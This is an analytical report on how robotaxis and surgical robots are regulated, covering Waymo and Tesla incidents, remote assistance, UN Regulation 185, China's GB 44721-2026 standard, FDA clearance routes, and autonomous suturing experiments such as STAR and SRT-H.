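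On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered a freeway construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the California DMV had seen "similar incidents" in May. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that nobody had been hurt in the construction-zone encounters. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets and went back to testing there with specialists at the wheel.

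This order was much narrower than the one against Cruise. Waymo could continue on city streets, and the DMV will lift the ban when the company shows that it has corrected the fault. The 2026 rules list such restrictions, including smaller fleets, shorter hours and the return of a human driver. A regulator that can ban a company from one type of road is more likely to act early than one whose main option is to shut down the whole service.

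### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla had sold Level 2 systems to customers for years and proposed to improve the same technology until the driver became unnecessary. In June 2025 it began carrying passengers in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car but not steer it. In January 2026 it started offering some rides with no employee aboard.

Expansion was slow at first. KEDT reported, using a state tracker, that 42 Tesla robotaxis were registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, when the service added San Antonio. These figures don't show how many carried passengers on a given day. Texas began requiring companies that year to register and to prepare emergency plans with the police, which is much less than California requires.

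In California, Tesla's rides still had a human driver. Teslarati explains that the state therefore treats the service like a chauffeured car, and the CPUC's Pat Tsen discusses the same classification in The Rideshare Guy's *The Driverless Digest*. The classification is reasonable, but a passenger who has booked a "robotaxi" might not realize it applies.

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles in their cars, far more than Waymo has driven, but those miles measure the car and its driver together. A person may have prevented the crash that would have shown the system was not ready. Rides with a monitor have the same problem to a lesser degree. California's deployment rules exclude driver-assistance systems from their definition of an autonomous vehicle, so customers' miles do not count towards the required 50,000.

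According to KEDT, Tesla claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since the Austin launch. That would be meaningful over enough miles. RAND's threshold is 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, and only miles driven without a monitor should count. By saying "caused", Tesla also leaves out injuries that it attributes to somebody else. In its 2025 crash reports to NHTSA, Tesla withheld the descriptions of what happened as confidential, while Waymo's were public. Tesla's cars may be safe, but outsiders have far less information to check this than they have for Waymo's.

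### The person at the other end

Every driverless service has people in a control room. California's January draft, like SAE, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. If a Waymo car's software cannot determine whether a lane is closed, the car can send pictures to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path. The car must still avoid collisions along the way.

The number of staff gives some idea of how much help the cars need. Waymo told Congress in early 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Neither figure shows how often the cars would have made a mistake without help.

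A human assistant can also introduce an error. The National Transportation Safety Board described a case in Austin in January 2026 in which a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Better perception might have made the query unnecessary.

Dependence on the control room became clearer on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but some sent requests for confirmation to human assistants, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cars waited in junctions and held up traffic. A control room staffed for an ordinary evening may have too few people when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once.

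Waymo's cars have to respond without human help when a pedestrian steps out in front of them, so critics are wrong to imply that they are secretly remote-controlled. But staff are on call at other times during the trip, and a safety case for the service therefore has to include the control room. California now asks about the delay on the communication link, staff training and the plan for losing the connection. Police and firefighters must also be able to reach, within 30 seconds, someone who can immobilise the car or have it moved.

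### German, European, British and American law

Outside California the same functions fall to different people.

| Place | Who approves the vehicle | Who approves the service | Main continuing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal motor transport authority | State authority, for a defined area | Keeper provides a technical supervisor |
| European Union | National type-approval authority | Left to member states | Manufacturer reports on safety in use |
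| Great Britain | Transport secretary | Transport secretary or licensing authority | Named company answers for how the car drives |
| United States | Nobody before sale; manufacturer self-certifies | States, if anyone | Crash reports to NHTSA |

Germany changed its road traffic law in July 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in regular service. Under the law, a person called the technical supervisor can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously. This gives remote assistance a legal status that most American states have left vague. The law also requires approval of each operating area, which suits a technology that works in some places before others. Robotaxis did not immediately follow in large numbers. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was still planning the first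 steps, which were to map streets and test with specialist drivers.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers the vehicle's driving system. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks its safety case and runs its own tests. As adopted, the regulation applied to small series of no more than 1,500 vehicles per type a year. Its suggested target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the American rate in RAND's calculation. Demonstrating it through road testing alone would take about 750 million miles without a death. An authority can therefore use the target to judge a safety case, but not as a pass mark for a road test. The United Nations' 2026 regulation may eventually give more countries a common approval for such systems.

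Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest about responsibility. A car must be able to drive itself legally and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is engaged. If nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving it false safety information, can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Parliament had conduct like Cruise's in October 2023 in mind. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from 2026.

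In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments. Covington notes that the agency doesn't approve or comment on them, and that companies tend to submit high-level descriptions. In April 2025 the agency announced a new framework that kept crash reporting mandatory but reduced some of the paperwork, and made it easier to exempt vehicles from standards written for human drivers. Zoox's purpose-built vehicle, for example, has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer. Exemptions normally cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

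An exemption of this kind allows a car to lack a mirror but does not establish that it can drive itself. American states can assess this themselves, and California has tried to, but a company that dislikes one state's requirements can start in another. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas, told KEDT that Waymo and Tesla started offering rides in Austin partly because of Texas's permissive rules.

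## The 2026 UN and Chinese rules for automated driving

Companies can choose among countries as well as American states. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UNECE body behind the UN vehicle rules, voted for two sets of rules that should narrow the choice among countries. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) has the same technical requirements in a form that self-certifying countries, such as the United States, can also use. Five weeks later China published GB 44721-2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

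Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on divided roads. The two new rules cover automated driving in general, from motorway features to city taxis with no steering wheel. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach "technology neutral and use-case agnostic". Older regulations were written for vehicles with a human driver, so experts had to revise them too. By June they had submitted 92 amendments to 88 of those regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

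### Two treaties and a Chinese standard

| | UN Regulation 185 | The GTR | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Countries in a 1958 treaty | Countries in a 1998 treaty | China |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| Legal force | Binding where a country applies it | None until a country puts it into national law | Mandatory for sale |
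| Who checks | National approval authority | Depends on national law | Chinese authorities and third-party testers |
| Start | About 30 January 2027 | Each country decides | 1 July 2027 |

As with earlier UN vehicle rules, countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise one another's approvals. Under the United Nations (2026) treaty notice, dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. A country can also opt out individually. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* put the wait before entry into force at about a month, but the treaty notice is the better authority.

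The GTR has no such date. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after such a vote, each party to the treaty should start the process of bringing all or part of the text into its own law, and that a party that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

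China has moved furthest, with a binding standard and a start date. The American regulator, NHTSA, has so far turned to guidance. In July 2026 it opened a year-long comment period on an update to its voluntary advice, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash. American manufacturers will therefore continue to certify their own cars for some time, without having to show anyone the safety case that the United States voted for in Geneva.

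### What the manufacturer has to show

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on company processes, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. UN officials call this combination a multi-pillar assessment because no single kind of evidence is enough.

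The authority audits both the car and the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes staff use to find, reduce and track risks. An auditor might take one hazard from the company's records and ask who assessed it, what the engineers changed and who accepted the remaining risk. A good result suggests that the company would notice a problem, but it is weak evidence of how well a particular car drives.

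The manufacturer then submits a safety case, which must cover normal driving, critical situations in which a crash is possible, and system failures. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the benchmark as a competent human driver. Within its operating domain, the system must prevent deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

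The system must also avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably, though it will sometimes make others slow down. A British proposal for the official guidance gives joining a motorway from a slip road as an example of normal interaction. A line of robotaxis waiting in a junction for an answer from the control room would be much harder to defend. The definition of a road user also caused some argument, because the animal welfare group Sentient Futures wanted it to include animals. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of cyclists, but some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts put off the decision.

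Manufacturers test in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and have to justify their trust in the simulator. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises drafts from April and May on how to judge this evidence. An assessor can judge whether the tests cover enough by looking at driving conditions, the skills the car needs, types of scenario and traffic rules. The European Commission proposed these four criteria but conceded that none is sufficient alone. Tests with people should include the sort of people who will use the system, not only engineers.

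The drafts are less firm on the number of participants. One encourages manufacturers to explain the number they choose with calculations. Another, on tests of the fallback response, dropped its references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample. That looks like a mistake for any system that relies on a person to take over, because much depends on the slowest few drivers.

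The authority then runs its own tests. The assessor picks scenarios after reading the safety case, may use simulation, and can test the car inside, at the edge of or outside its operating domain. A collision does not automatically mean the car fails. Under an SAE proposal, the manufacturer must find the root cause of any collision in its road tests or the authority's tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show how the final version deals with the problem.

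Each vehicle carries a recorder for automated driving data, as Level 3 cars do under Regulation 157. After approval, the manufacturer reports crashes and other critical occurrences. Some reporting thresholds depend on what triggers the vehicle's crash recorder. Trade associations for car makers and their suppliers warned that sudden braking or the vehicle's last stop can trigger a lorry's crash recorder, and that neither is a reliable sign of a crash.

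Regulators want to detect danger before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested several warning measures on SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These results are encouraging, but automated cars may crash in different ways from human drivers. Cruise's car, for example, dragged a pedestrian after the collision, when its distance to the vehicle ahead was irrelevant.

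### With and without a fallback user

The most important division in the UN rules is between features that need a person ready to take over, which the drafters call ADSF-1, and features that do not, which they call ADSF-2. ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to SAE Level 3, and ADSF-2 to Levels 4 and 5. The rules exclude Level 2 because they require an automated driving system to be able to perform the whole driving task. This two-part division is a better basis for law than six numbered levels because it is based on whether a person has a duty to stay available.

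A car with an ADSF-1 feature must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. The person must be looking at an area relevant to driving, which under a draft of the guidance can be the windscreen, a window, a mirror or the instrument display. Regulation 171 does not count the instrument display as such an area for a Level 2 driver.

In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for tighter conditions, in proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The person would have to be in a position to reach the controls and show a suitable response to the handover. The car would have to stop any entertainment it provides when the handover begins, as Regulation 157 already requires for films on the car's own screen. The same countries complained that the new general rules do not clearly define when a handover begins. The narrower Regulation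 157 is clearer on this point because it counts time from the takeover request.

An ADSF-1 car can respond to a police officer's signal by handing control to the person in the driving seat. An ADSF-2 car does not need anyone ready to take over and may be empty, so the manufacturer needs another plan, such as help from a remote operator or a way for the officer to drive the car. If somebody aboard asks to drive, the October proposals would have the car begin the handover only if that person is available and able to take over.

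GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records SAE's position that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place when they leave their operating domain. The drafters call this stopped state a "mitigated risk condition", which is much the same as SAE's minimal risk condition. How far the stops may otherwise differ is unsettled, and experts removed one explanation from the guidance because they had not fully explored the question.

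The largest gap concerns remote assistance, which the drafters left for a second phase of work although every driverless taxi service depends on it. A British paper from October suggests considering what the system should do when it expects remote help and none arrives, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.

### China's standard

GB 44721-2026 replaces a recommended standard from 2024, which was voluntary. The new standard sets a legally binding minimum for access to the Chinese market, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

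The Chinese standard keeps numbered levels and applies to Levels 3 and 4 of a national scale that broadly follows SAE's. SAE calls its levels descriptive, but in China a system's level now helps determine whether a mandatory standard applies to it.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) is an online guide compiled with the help of language models, and its compiler does not present it as authoritative. According to its summary of the industry ministry's account, the manufacturer must have safety processes for the whole life of the product and prepare a safety file. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, including when it switches on and when it hands over control. A Level 3 system must monitor whether its user is able to take over, and the manufacturer must inform and train users.

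Inspectors review the company's processes and safety file, then confirm them with tests. Third-party testers follow three national standards: GB/T 41798 for track tests, GB/T 44719 for road tests and GB/T 47025 for simulation. The overall criterion for passing is the performance of an attentive driver, and the three standards give testers a common method for checking this.

The Chinese and UN systems therefore both combine tests with written argument. The ministry says its standard fully covers the core technical requirements of the GTR and adds national ones. China has moved towards the UN approach. According to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), the old standard covered the driving task, the fallback and the user interface. The new standard adds safety assurance and, as TechNode reports, remote assistance, which the UN postponed.

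A draft revision of China's road traffic law, published in August 2026, would also require every automated model to pass a test of its compliance with traffic rules before the authorities allow its production or import. A mandatory standard for that test was released for public comment in September. The draft revision would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the system is driving, unless the company proves that the system did not cause them.

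### A stopped car behind a lane change

An automated car is following another at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. Suppose the car in front is 4.5 metres long and leaves the lane 30 metres before the obstacle. The automated car first sees the obstacle at a distance of

distance = following gap + 4.5 m + 30 m

If it follows one second behind, it has 59.5 metres in which to stop. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², it stops in about 52 metres and avoids the collision. With a one-second delay, it hits the vehicle at about 31 km/h. If it followed two seconds behind, it would have 84.5 metres and, with the half-second delay, could stop by braking at only 4.5 m/s².

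Much of the safety in this situation therefore comes from the gap the system chose before anything went wrong. A safety case has to connect that choice in normal driving to what happens in the critical situation. The manufacturer would claim that the car keeps a sufficient gap in normal driving, and that it detects the obstacle and brakes in time when the critical situation occurs. For a failure, such as a radar that stops working, the manufacturer would have to show that another sensor can do the job or that the car slows down.

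A fallback user makes no difference to the braking, because a car one second behind would reach the obstacle in 2.4 seconds, less than the average takeover time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled. Afterwards, a fallback user can drive round the stopped vehicle, while a car without one has to find its own way past or wait for help.

Applied to this hazard, the two systems would ask for roughly the following.

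| Stage | UN rules | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company processes | Records for the audit, showing how staff found and tracked the hazard | Similar records for the review of safety assurance |
| Written argument | Claims and evidence for normal, critical and failure situations | Safety file showing performance no worse than an attentive driver's |
| Manufacturer's tests | Simulation, track and road results, with reasons for the gaps and speeds chosen | Test evidence to support the safety file |
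| Official tests | Assessor decides whether to stage the hazard, and how | Third-party testers apply the national track, road and simulation standards |
| After approval | Reports of crashes and critical occurrences | Continuing safety duties, with recorder data under a separate mandatory standard |

Under Regulation 157, testers stage this situation for every applicant. Regulation 185 leaves more to the assessor, who may find the evidence on revealed obstacles convincing and use the test day for something else.

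### Fixed tests or an audited argument

A fixed test makes cars comparable. If two cars face the same obstacle at the same speed and only one hits it, anyone can tell which did better without reading hundreds of pages of documentation. The manufacturer knows in advance what the authority expects, and a small authority can run the test without a team of machine learning specialists. But engineers can tune a car for a known test, and a car that passes may still fail in a situation that wasn't tested.

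A safety case can cover more hazards than fixed tests, since the manufacturer has to explain why its list of hazards is complete enough. But the manufacturer can still miss one. The engineers at Uber who overlooked jaywalkers might well have left them out of a safety case too. A duty to report and correct unforeseen hazards after approval is probably better protection against them, and it could be combined with fixed tests as easily as with safety cases.

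Arguments are also hard to compare when assessors lack a common way of judging them. In September 2026 British officials reviewed Regulation 185 and found that some requirements had no instructions for assessing them, while some assessment instructions didn't correspond to any requirement. Two authorities could therefore apply the regulation in good faith and reach different decisions. UN experts adopted a version of a guidance document that month, which should help but isn't binding.

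New technology complicates the usual reason for preferring safety cases to track tests, which is that safety cases adapt better. Some companies now use a single neural network for everything from perception to the choice of manoeuvre. Japan warned in October that such end-to-end systems make it hard to see how the car reached a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of a crash. A safety case has to explain all of these. A track test avoids the difficulty because it only checks what the car does, such as whether it stops. The Netherlands has proposed regulating how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. That would save work, but approval would depend even more on the company's processes and less on the car.

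It is better to require both a short set of fixed tests as a minimum and a safety case to cover what the tests leave out. China's use of national test standards is closer to this than Regulation 185 is. The UN could build on the numerical requirements and track tests already in Regulation 157.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and runs motor sport, welcomed the UN rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) its advocacy director Stefano Ammirati called them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". Governments seem to agree, since in November seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, proposed at least two more rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. The first approvals under Regulation 185 will therefore be based on rules that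 are still changing.

Much then depends on the safety case's assessor, who has to understand simulators, sensors, human behaviour and neural networks. Few authorities have many such staff. British officials have raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier selling to several manufacturers would face one thorough audit instead of several. They also noted that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

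Mutual recognition makes the competence of each approval authority matter to other countries. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked during the drafting whether the regulation's provisions on that competence would also apply to authorities that merely receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority granting it. That is reasonable, because recognition would be pointless if every country repeated the assessment. But it means that a manufacturer can take its safety case to the authority it expects to be easiest to convince, and drivers in every other country applying the regulation will share the road with the approved vehicles.

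## Surgical robots, 2017 to 2026

Surgical robots have a scale of levels that closely resembles SAE's, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not clear a robot by its level. Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed the scale in *Medical robotics* (2017), a *Science Robotics* editorial, to start a discussion about regulation. Lee, Baker and colleagues adapted it in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024) and applied it to robots on the American market. The examples for Levels 2 and 3 below come from the 2024 paper.

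| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Robot copies the surgeon's movements, perhaps on a smaller scale | Da Vinci, which a surgeon operates from a console |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Surgeon steers throughout, robot guides or restrains the movement | Mako, a bone-cutting arm that resists leaving the planned area |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Surgeon specifies and starts a task, robot performs it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
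| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Robot proposes a plan, surgeon chooses or approves it | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4 | High autonomy | Robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | None cleared by 2023 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Robot performs the whole operation | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

A doctor supervises a Level 4 surgical robot, much as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee. An SAE Level 4 car needs no human supervisor, so Level 4 means less independence in surgery than in driving.

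Raters also disagree about the same machines. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for operations without a robot, which moves the da Vinci up to Level 1. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from August 2026, puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4. That level seems too high under the original definition, because the surgeon sets the laser's parameters beforehand and the machine makes no medical decision.

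### Degree of autonomy in IEC TR 60601-4-1

In May 2017 the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment with a "degree of autonomy". The report is guidance rather than a mandatory standard, and IEC (2017) describes it as helping manufacturers with risk management and usability engineering.

*Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) explains that the technical report offers three methods of estimating the degree of autonomy but no way to convert results between them. One method is based on whether a person or a computer generates the possible actions, selects one, carries it out and monitors the result. Like the four-function model of 2000, it rates each part of the work separately.

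The technical report does not link a degree of autonomy to a level of risk. Chinzei considers this one of its most important messages, since a more autonomous device is not necessarily more dangerous than a less autonomous one. Autonomy creates new ways for a hazardous situation to arise, but not new hazards. A drill can cut a nerve whoever controls it, but when the robot controls it, the cause may be a misaligned scan or a surgeon who has lost track of what the robot is doing.

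Chinzei also led the group that drafted IEC 80601-2-77, the first international safety standard for surgical robots, which he expected many countries to make mandatory. Its scope includes motion control, electrical leakage and collisions. It has no requirements specific to autonomy, because he thought the field needed more experience before a mandatory standard included them. Its catalogue entry, IEC (2019), now marks it for revision.

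### Three routes to the American market

In 2026 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava for a list of operations that included gastric bypass, gallbladder removal and appendix removal, according to NDTV Profit's *Johnson & Johnson Enters Robotic Surgery Market; Flagship Device Gets FDA Nod*. An analyst expected the company to submit another application, for hernia repair, after finishing clinical studies. A new use can therefore require new evidence even if the surgeon controls the robot in the same way.

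The agency also puts each type of device in one of three risk classes. A device's class and whether a comparable device exists determine its regulatory route. In 1993 the agency cleared AESOP, a robotic arm that holds a surgical camera, as a Class II (moderate-risk) device, and Lee and colleagues found that the agency still treated all surgical robots as Class II.

| Route | When it applies | Evidence |
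|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A comparable device is legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device, often from laboratory tests alone |
| De Novo | No comparable device, low or moderate risk | Tests, and often clinical data, showing that specific controls can manage the risks |
| Premarket approval | High risk (Class III) | Proof that the device itself is safe and effective, normally from clinical trials |

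Under 510(k), the new device must have the same intended use as the comparable device, called the predicate. Its technology may differ from the predicate's only if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey, now more than a decade old, that put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. The survey also gave average times of 10 and 54 months, but these are not comparable because the first runs from the formal application and the second from the company's first contact with the FDA. The difference in cost gives a manufacturer a strong financial reason to look for a predicate.

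### When a new function has no predicate

Suppose a company adds automatic stitching to a robot that surgeons have controlled by hand. The intended use, joining tissue, may not change, but reviewers would now have to ask whether the software can find the edge of the bowel and how quickly a surgeon would notice a misplaced stitch. If the FDA regards these as different safety questions from those the older robot raised, the older robot cannot serve as the predicate.

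The company can then make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and sets special controls, which might include accuracy tests, clinical data or surgeon training. Later stitching robots can use the first one as their predicate and go through 510(k). If no set of controls would be enough, the device stays in Class III and needs premarket approval.

AquaBeam entered the market through De Novo in 2017. Lee and colleagues rate TSolution One a level higher than AquaBeam, but it went through the cheaper 510(k) route in 2015. A higher level of autonomy therefore does not by itself rule out 510(k).

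The surgeon-controlled Anovo system shows how further clearances can follow a De Novo decision. According to its maker, Momentis Surgical (2026), the FDA first authorised it for operations through the vagina, then cleared it for hernia repair through a single opening in the abdomen, and in July 2026 cleared a version that uses several openings. Critics worry about "predicate creep", in which a series of modest changes, each compared with the previous device, leads to one very different from the original. A company could automate an operation in the same gradual way, without having to justify the whole change in any single application.

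The FDA might not be the right authority for robots at the highest levels of autonomy. Yang and colleagues point out that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggest that the FDA could certify the safety of the design and the medical profession could license the robot, as it does human surgeons. However, human surgeons are licensed on the assumption that they will be much the same a year later, whereas a robot's software may have changed considerably by then.

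### What supported 49 clearances

Lee and colleagues searched FDA databases for surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and identified 49 robots, including 15 older models that received further clearances during the period. They rated each robot by its most autonomous capability.

| Level | Robots | Share of all robots | Robots with clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
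| 1 | 42 | 86% | 13 (31%) |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 3 (75%) |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 3 (100%) |
| Total | 49 | 100% | 19 (39%) |

Forty-four of the robots had entered the market through the 510(k) pathway and five through De Novo. The three Level 3 robots, which respectively mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants, had all received their first clearance by 2015. The highest level on the market therefore did not rise in the following eight years, although new Level 2 robots appeared.

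The robots with more autonomy had clinical data more often, which suggests that the FDA may already ask for more evidence about automated functions, even without a rule based on levels. But only seven robots were above Level 1, and they do very different jobs. The count also doesn't measure how good the clinical data were.

Lee and colleagues found another three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that was absent from the FDA's public summaries. The researchers did not investigate why. The companies may have exaggerated, or the summaries may be incomplete, but a hospital comparing the advertising with the summaries could not tell which.

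### STAR's bowel stitches

The most autonomous cleared robots work mainly on bone or skin, or guide a needle along a planned path. Soft tissue is harder because it moves and changes shape during the operation. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) on joining two ends of a bowel by keyhole surgery.

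STAR has one arm for a suturing tool and another for a camera. It waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, locates fluorescent markers on the bowel and proposes two sets of stitches. The operator chooses one. STAR places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulls the thread tight and takes another image. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 millimetres, it prompts the operator to start a new plan. The operator also corrects and repeats any stitch that misses. This is Level 3 by Yang's definitions.

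On artificial bowel, STAR placed 83 per cent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. It took 55 minutes on average, against 51 for surgeons working by hand and 32 for surgeons using a da Vinci. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than the da Vinci surgeons, because the standard deviation of its spacing was 26 per cent of the average, against 41 per cent for theirs. However, those surgeons put their stitches much closer together, and their standard deviation in millimetres was slightly smaller, at 0.65 against STAR's 0.80.

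The team then operated on four live pigs with STAR and on one by hand.

| Measure | STAR, four pigs | Surgeon, one pig |
|---|---|---|
| Stitches | 86 | 21 |
| Correct at first attempt | 66% | 57% |
| Average time | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Joins that held the full test pressure | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 |

All the animals survived the week until the examination, and their wounds had healed similarly. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at making a join that doesn't leak. The pressure tests only weakly support this. Two of STAR's four joins and the surgeon's one held at 1.2 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure tested, but STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. With only one animal for comparison, nobody can tell whether the robot caused the difference.

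STAR also had less autonomy in the pigs than on the artificial bowel. For safety, the operator had to fine-tune its starting position and approve each firing of the needle. A robot that needs approval for each stitch is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### SRT-H's gallbladders

*SRT-H* (2025) describes a robot that learned by imitation, whereas STAR's engineers had programmed the stages of its task. Axel Krieger, who also worked on STAR, led the team. The robot learned from videos of surgeons removing gallbladders from dead pigs, with captions describing what the surgeons were doing. One part of its software gives an instruction in words, either for the next step or to correct a mistake, and another part turns the instruction into movements.

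Iversen (2025) reported in *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos* that SRT-H performed a sequence of 17 tasks, including identifying ducts, placing clips and cutting. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human intervention, though according to Electronics360 it was slower than a surgeon. SRT-H can recover from its own errors, which is an advance on STAR, which needed its operator to correct missed stitches.

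But the test used organs that the researchers had removed from the animals, so there was no breathing, and no bleeding for the robot to control. Eight successes also establish little about reliability. By the calculation that RAND used for miles without a death, the highest failure rate *F* still compatible with eight clean runs, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − *F*)⁸ = 0.05, so *F* ≈ 0.31

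A robot that failed in nearly a third of operations would have a one in twenty chance of matching SRT-H's perfect record. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 operations without a failure. In a GDN Online report, Krieger likened SRT-H to an autonomous vehicle that can "navigate any road, in any condition". That describes SAE Level 5, but the evidence for SRT-H is closer to a small number of successes under test conditions.

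*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reported no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in patients. It presumably excluded the robots that surgeons already use on patients to mill bone to an approved plan. In August 2026 another review, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, still cited STAR's operations on four pigs as the most advanced preclinical example.

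### From a pig to a clearance

To obtain clearance, a company would have to turn such a prototype into a product with a fixed design and a stated use. For STAR, one practical problem is the fluorescent markers. Saeidi and colleagues expected difficulty getting approval to leave them in patients, so they developed software that finds the corners of the bowel without markers. They trained it on 25 images and tested it on 25 others from the same 45-second video of an artificial bowel. This was a reasonable first step, but it doesn't show how well the software would work on a different patient.

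The company would then need trials in people, which normally require the FDA's permission for a device this risky. A trial of bowel stitching would have to count leaks, infections and repeat operations over weeks or months, since consistent stitches matter only if they prevent these. It would also have to test how well surgeons supervise the robot. The operator in the pig surgeries knew the system and approved every stitch, but a surgeon who has watched a robot place 500 good stitches may be slow to stop a bad one.

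### Approving software changes in advance

A significant change to a cleared robot's software normally needs a new 510(k). But since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how it will control the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

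Moon Surgical (2026) used such a plan to update ScoPilot, the AI assistance that its Maestro robot provides during keyhole surgery, with data on newly observed instruments and clinical set-ups. Such changes suit a plan well because engineers can define the test in advance. They might require the software to recognise a new instrument in a given share of videos it has never processed, with no loss of accuracy on the old instruments.

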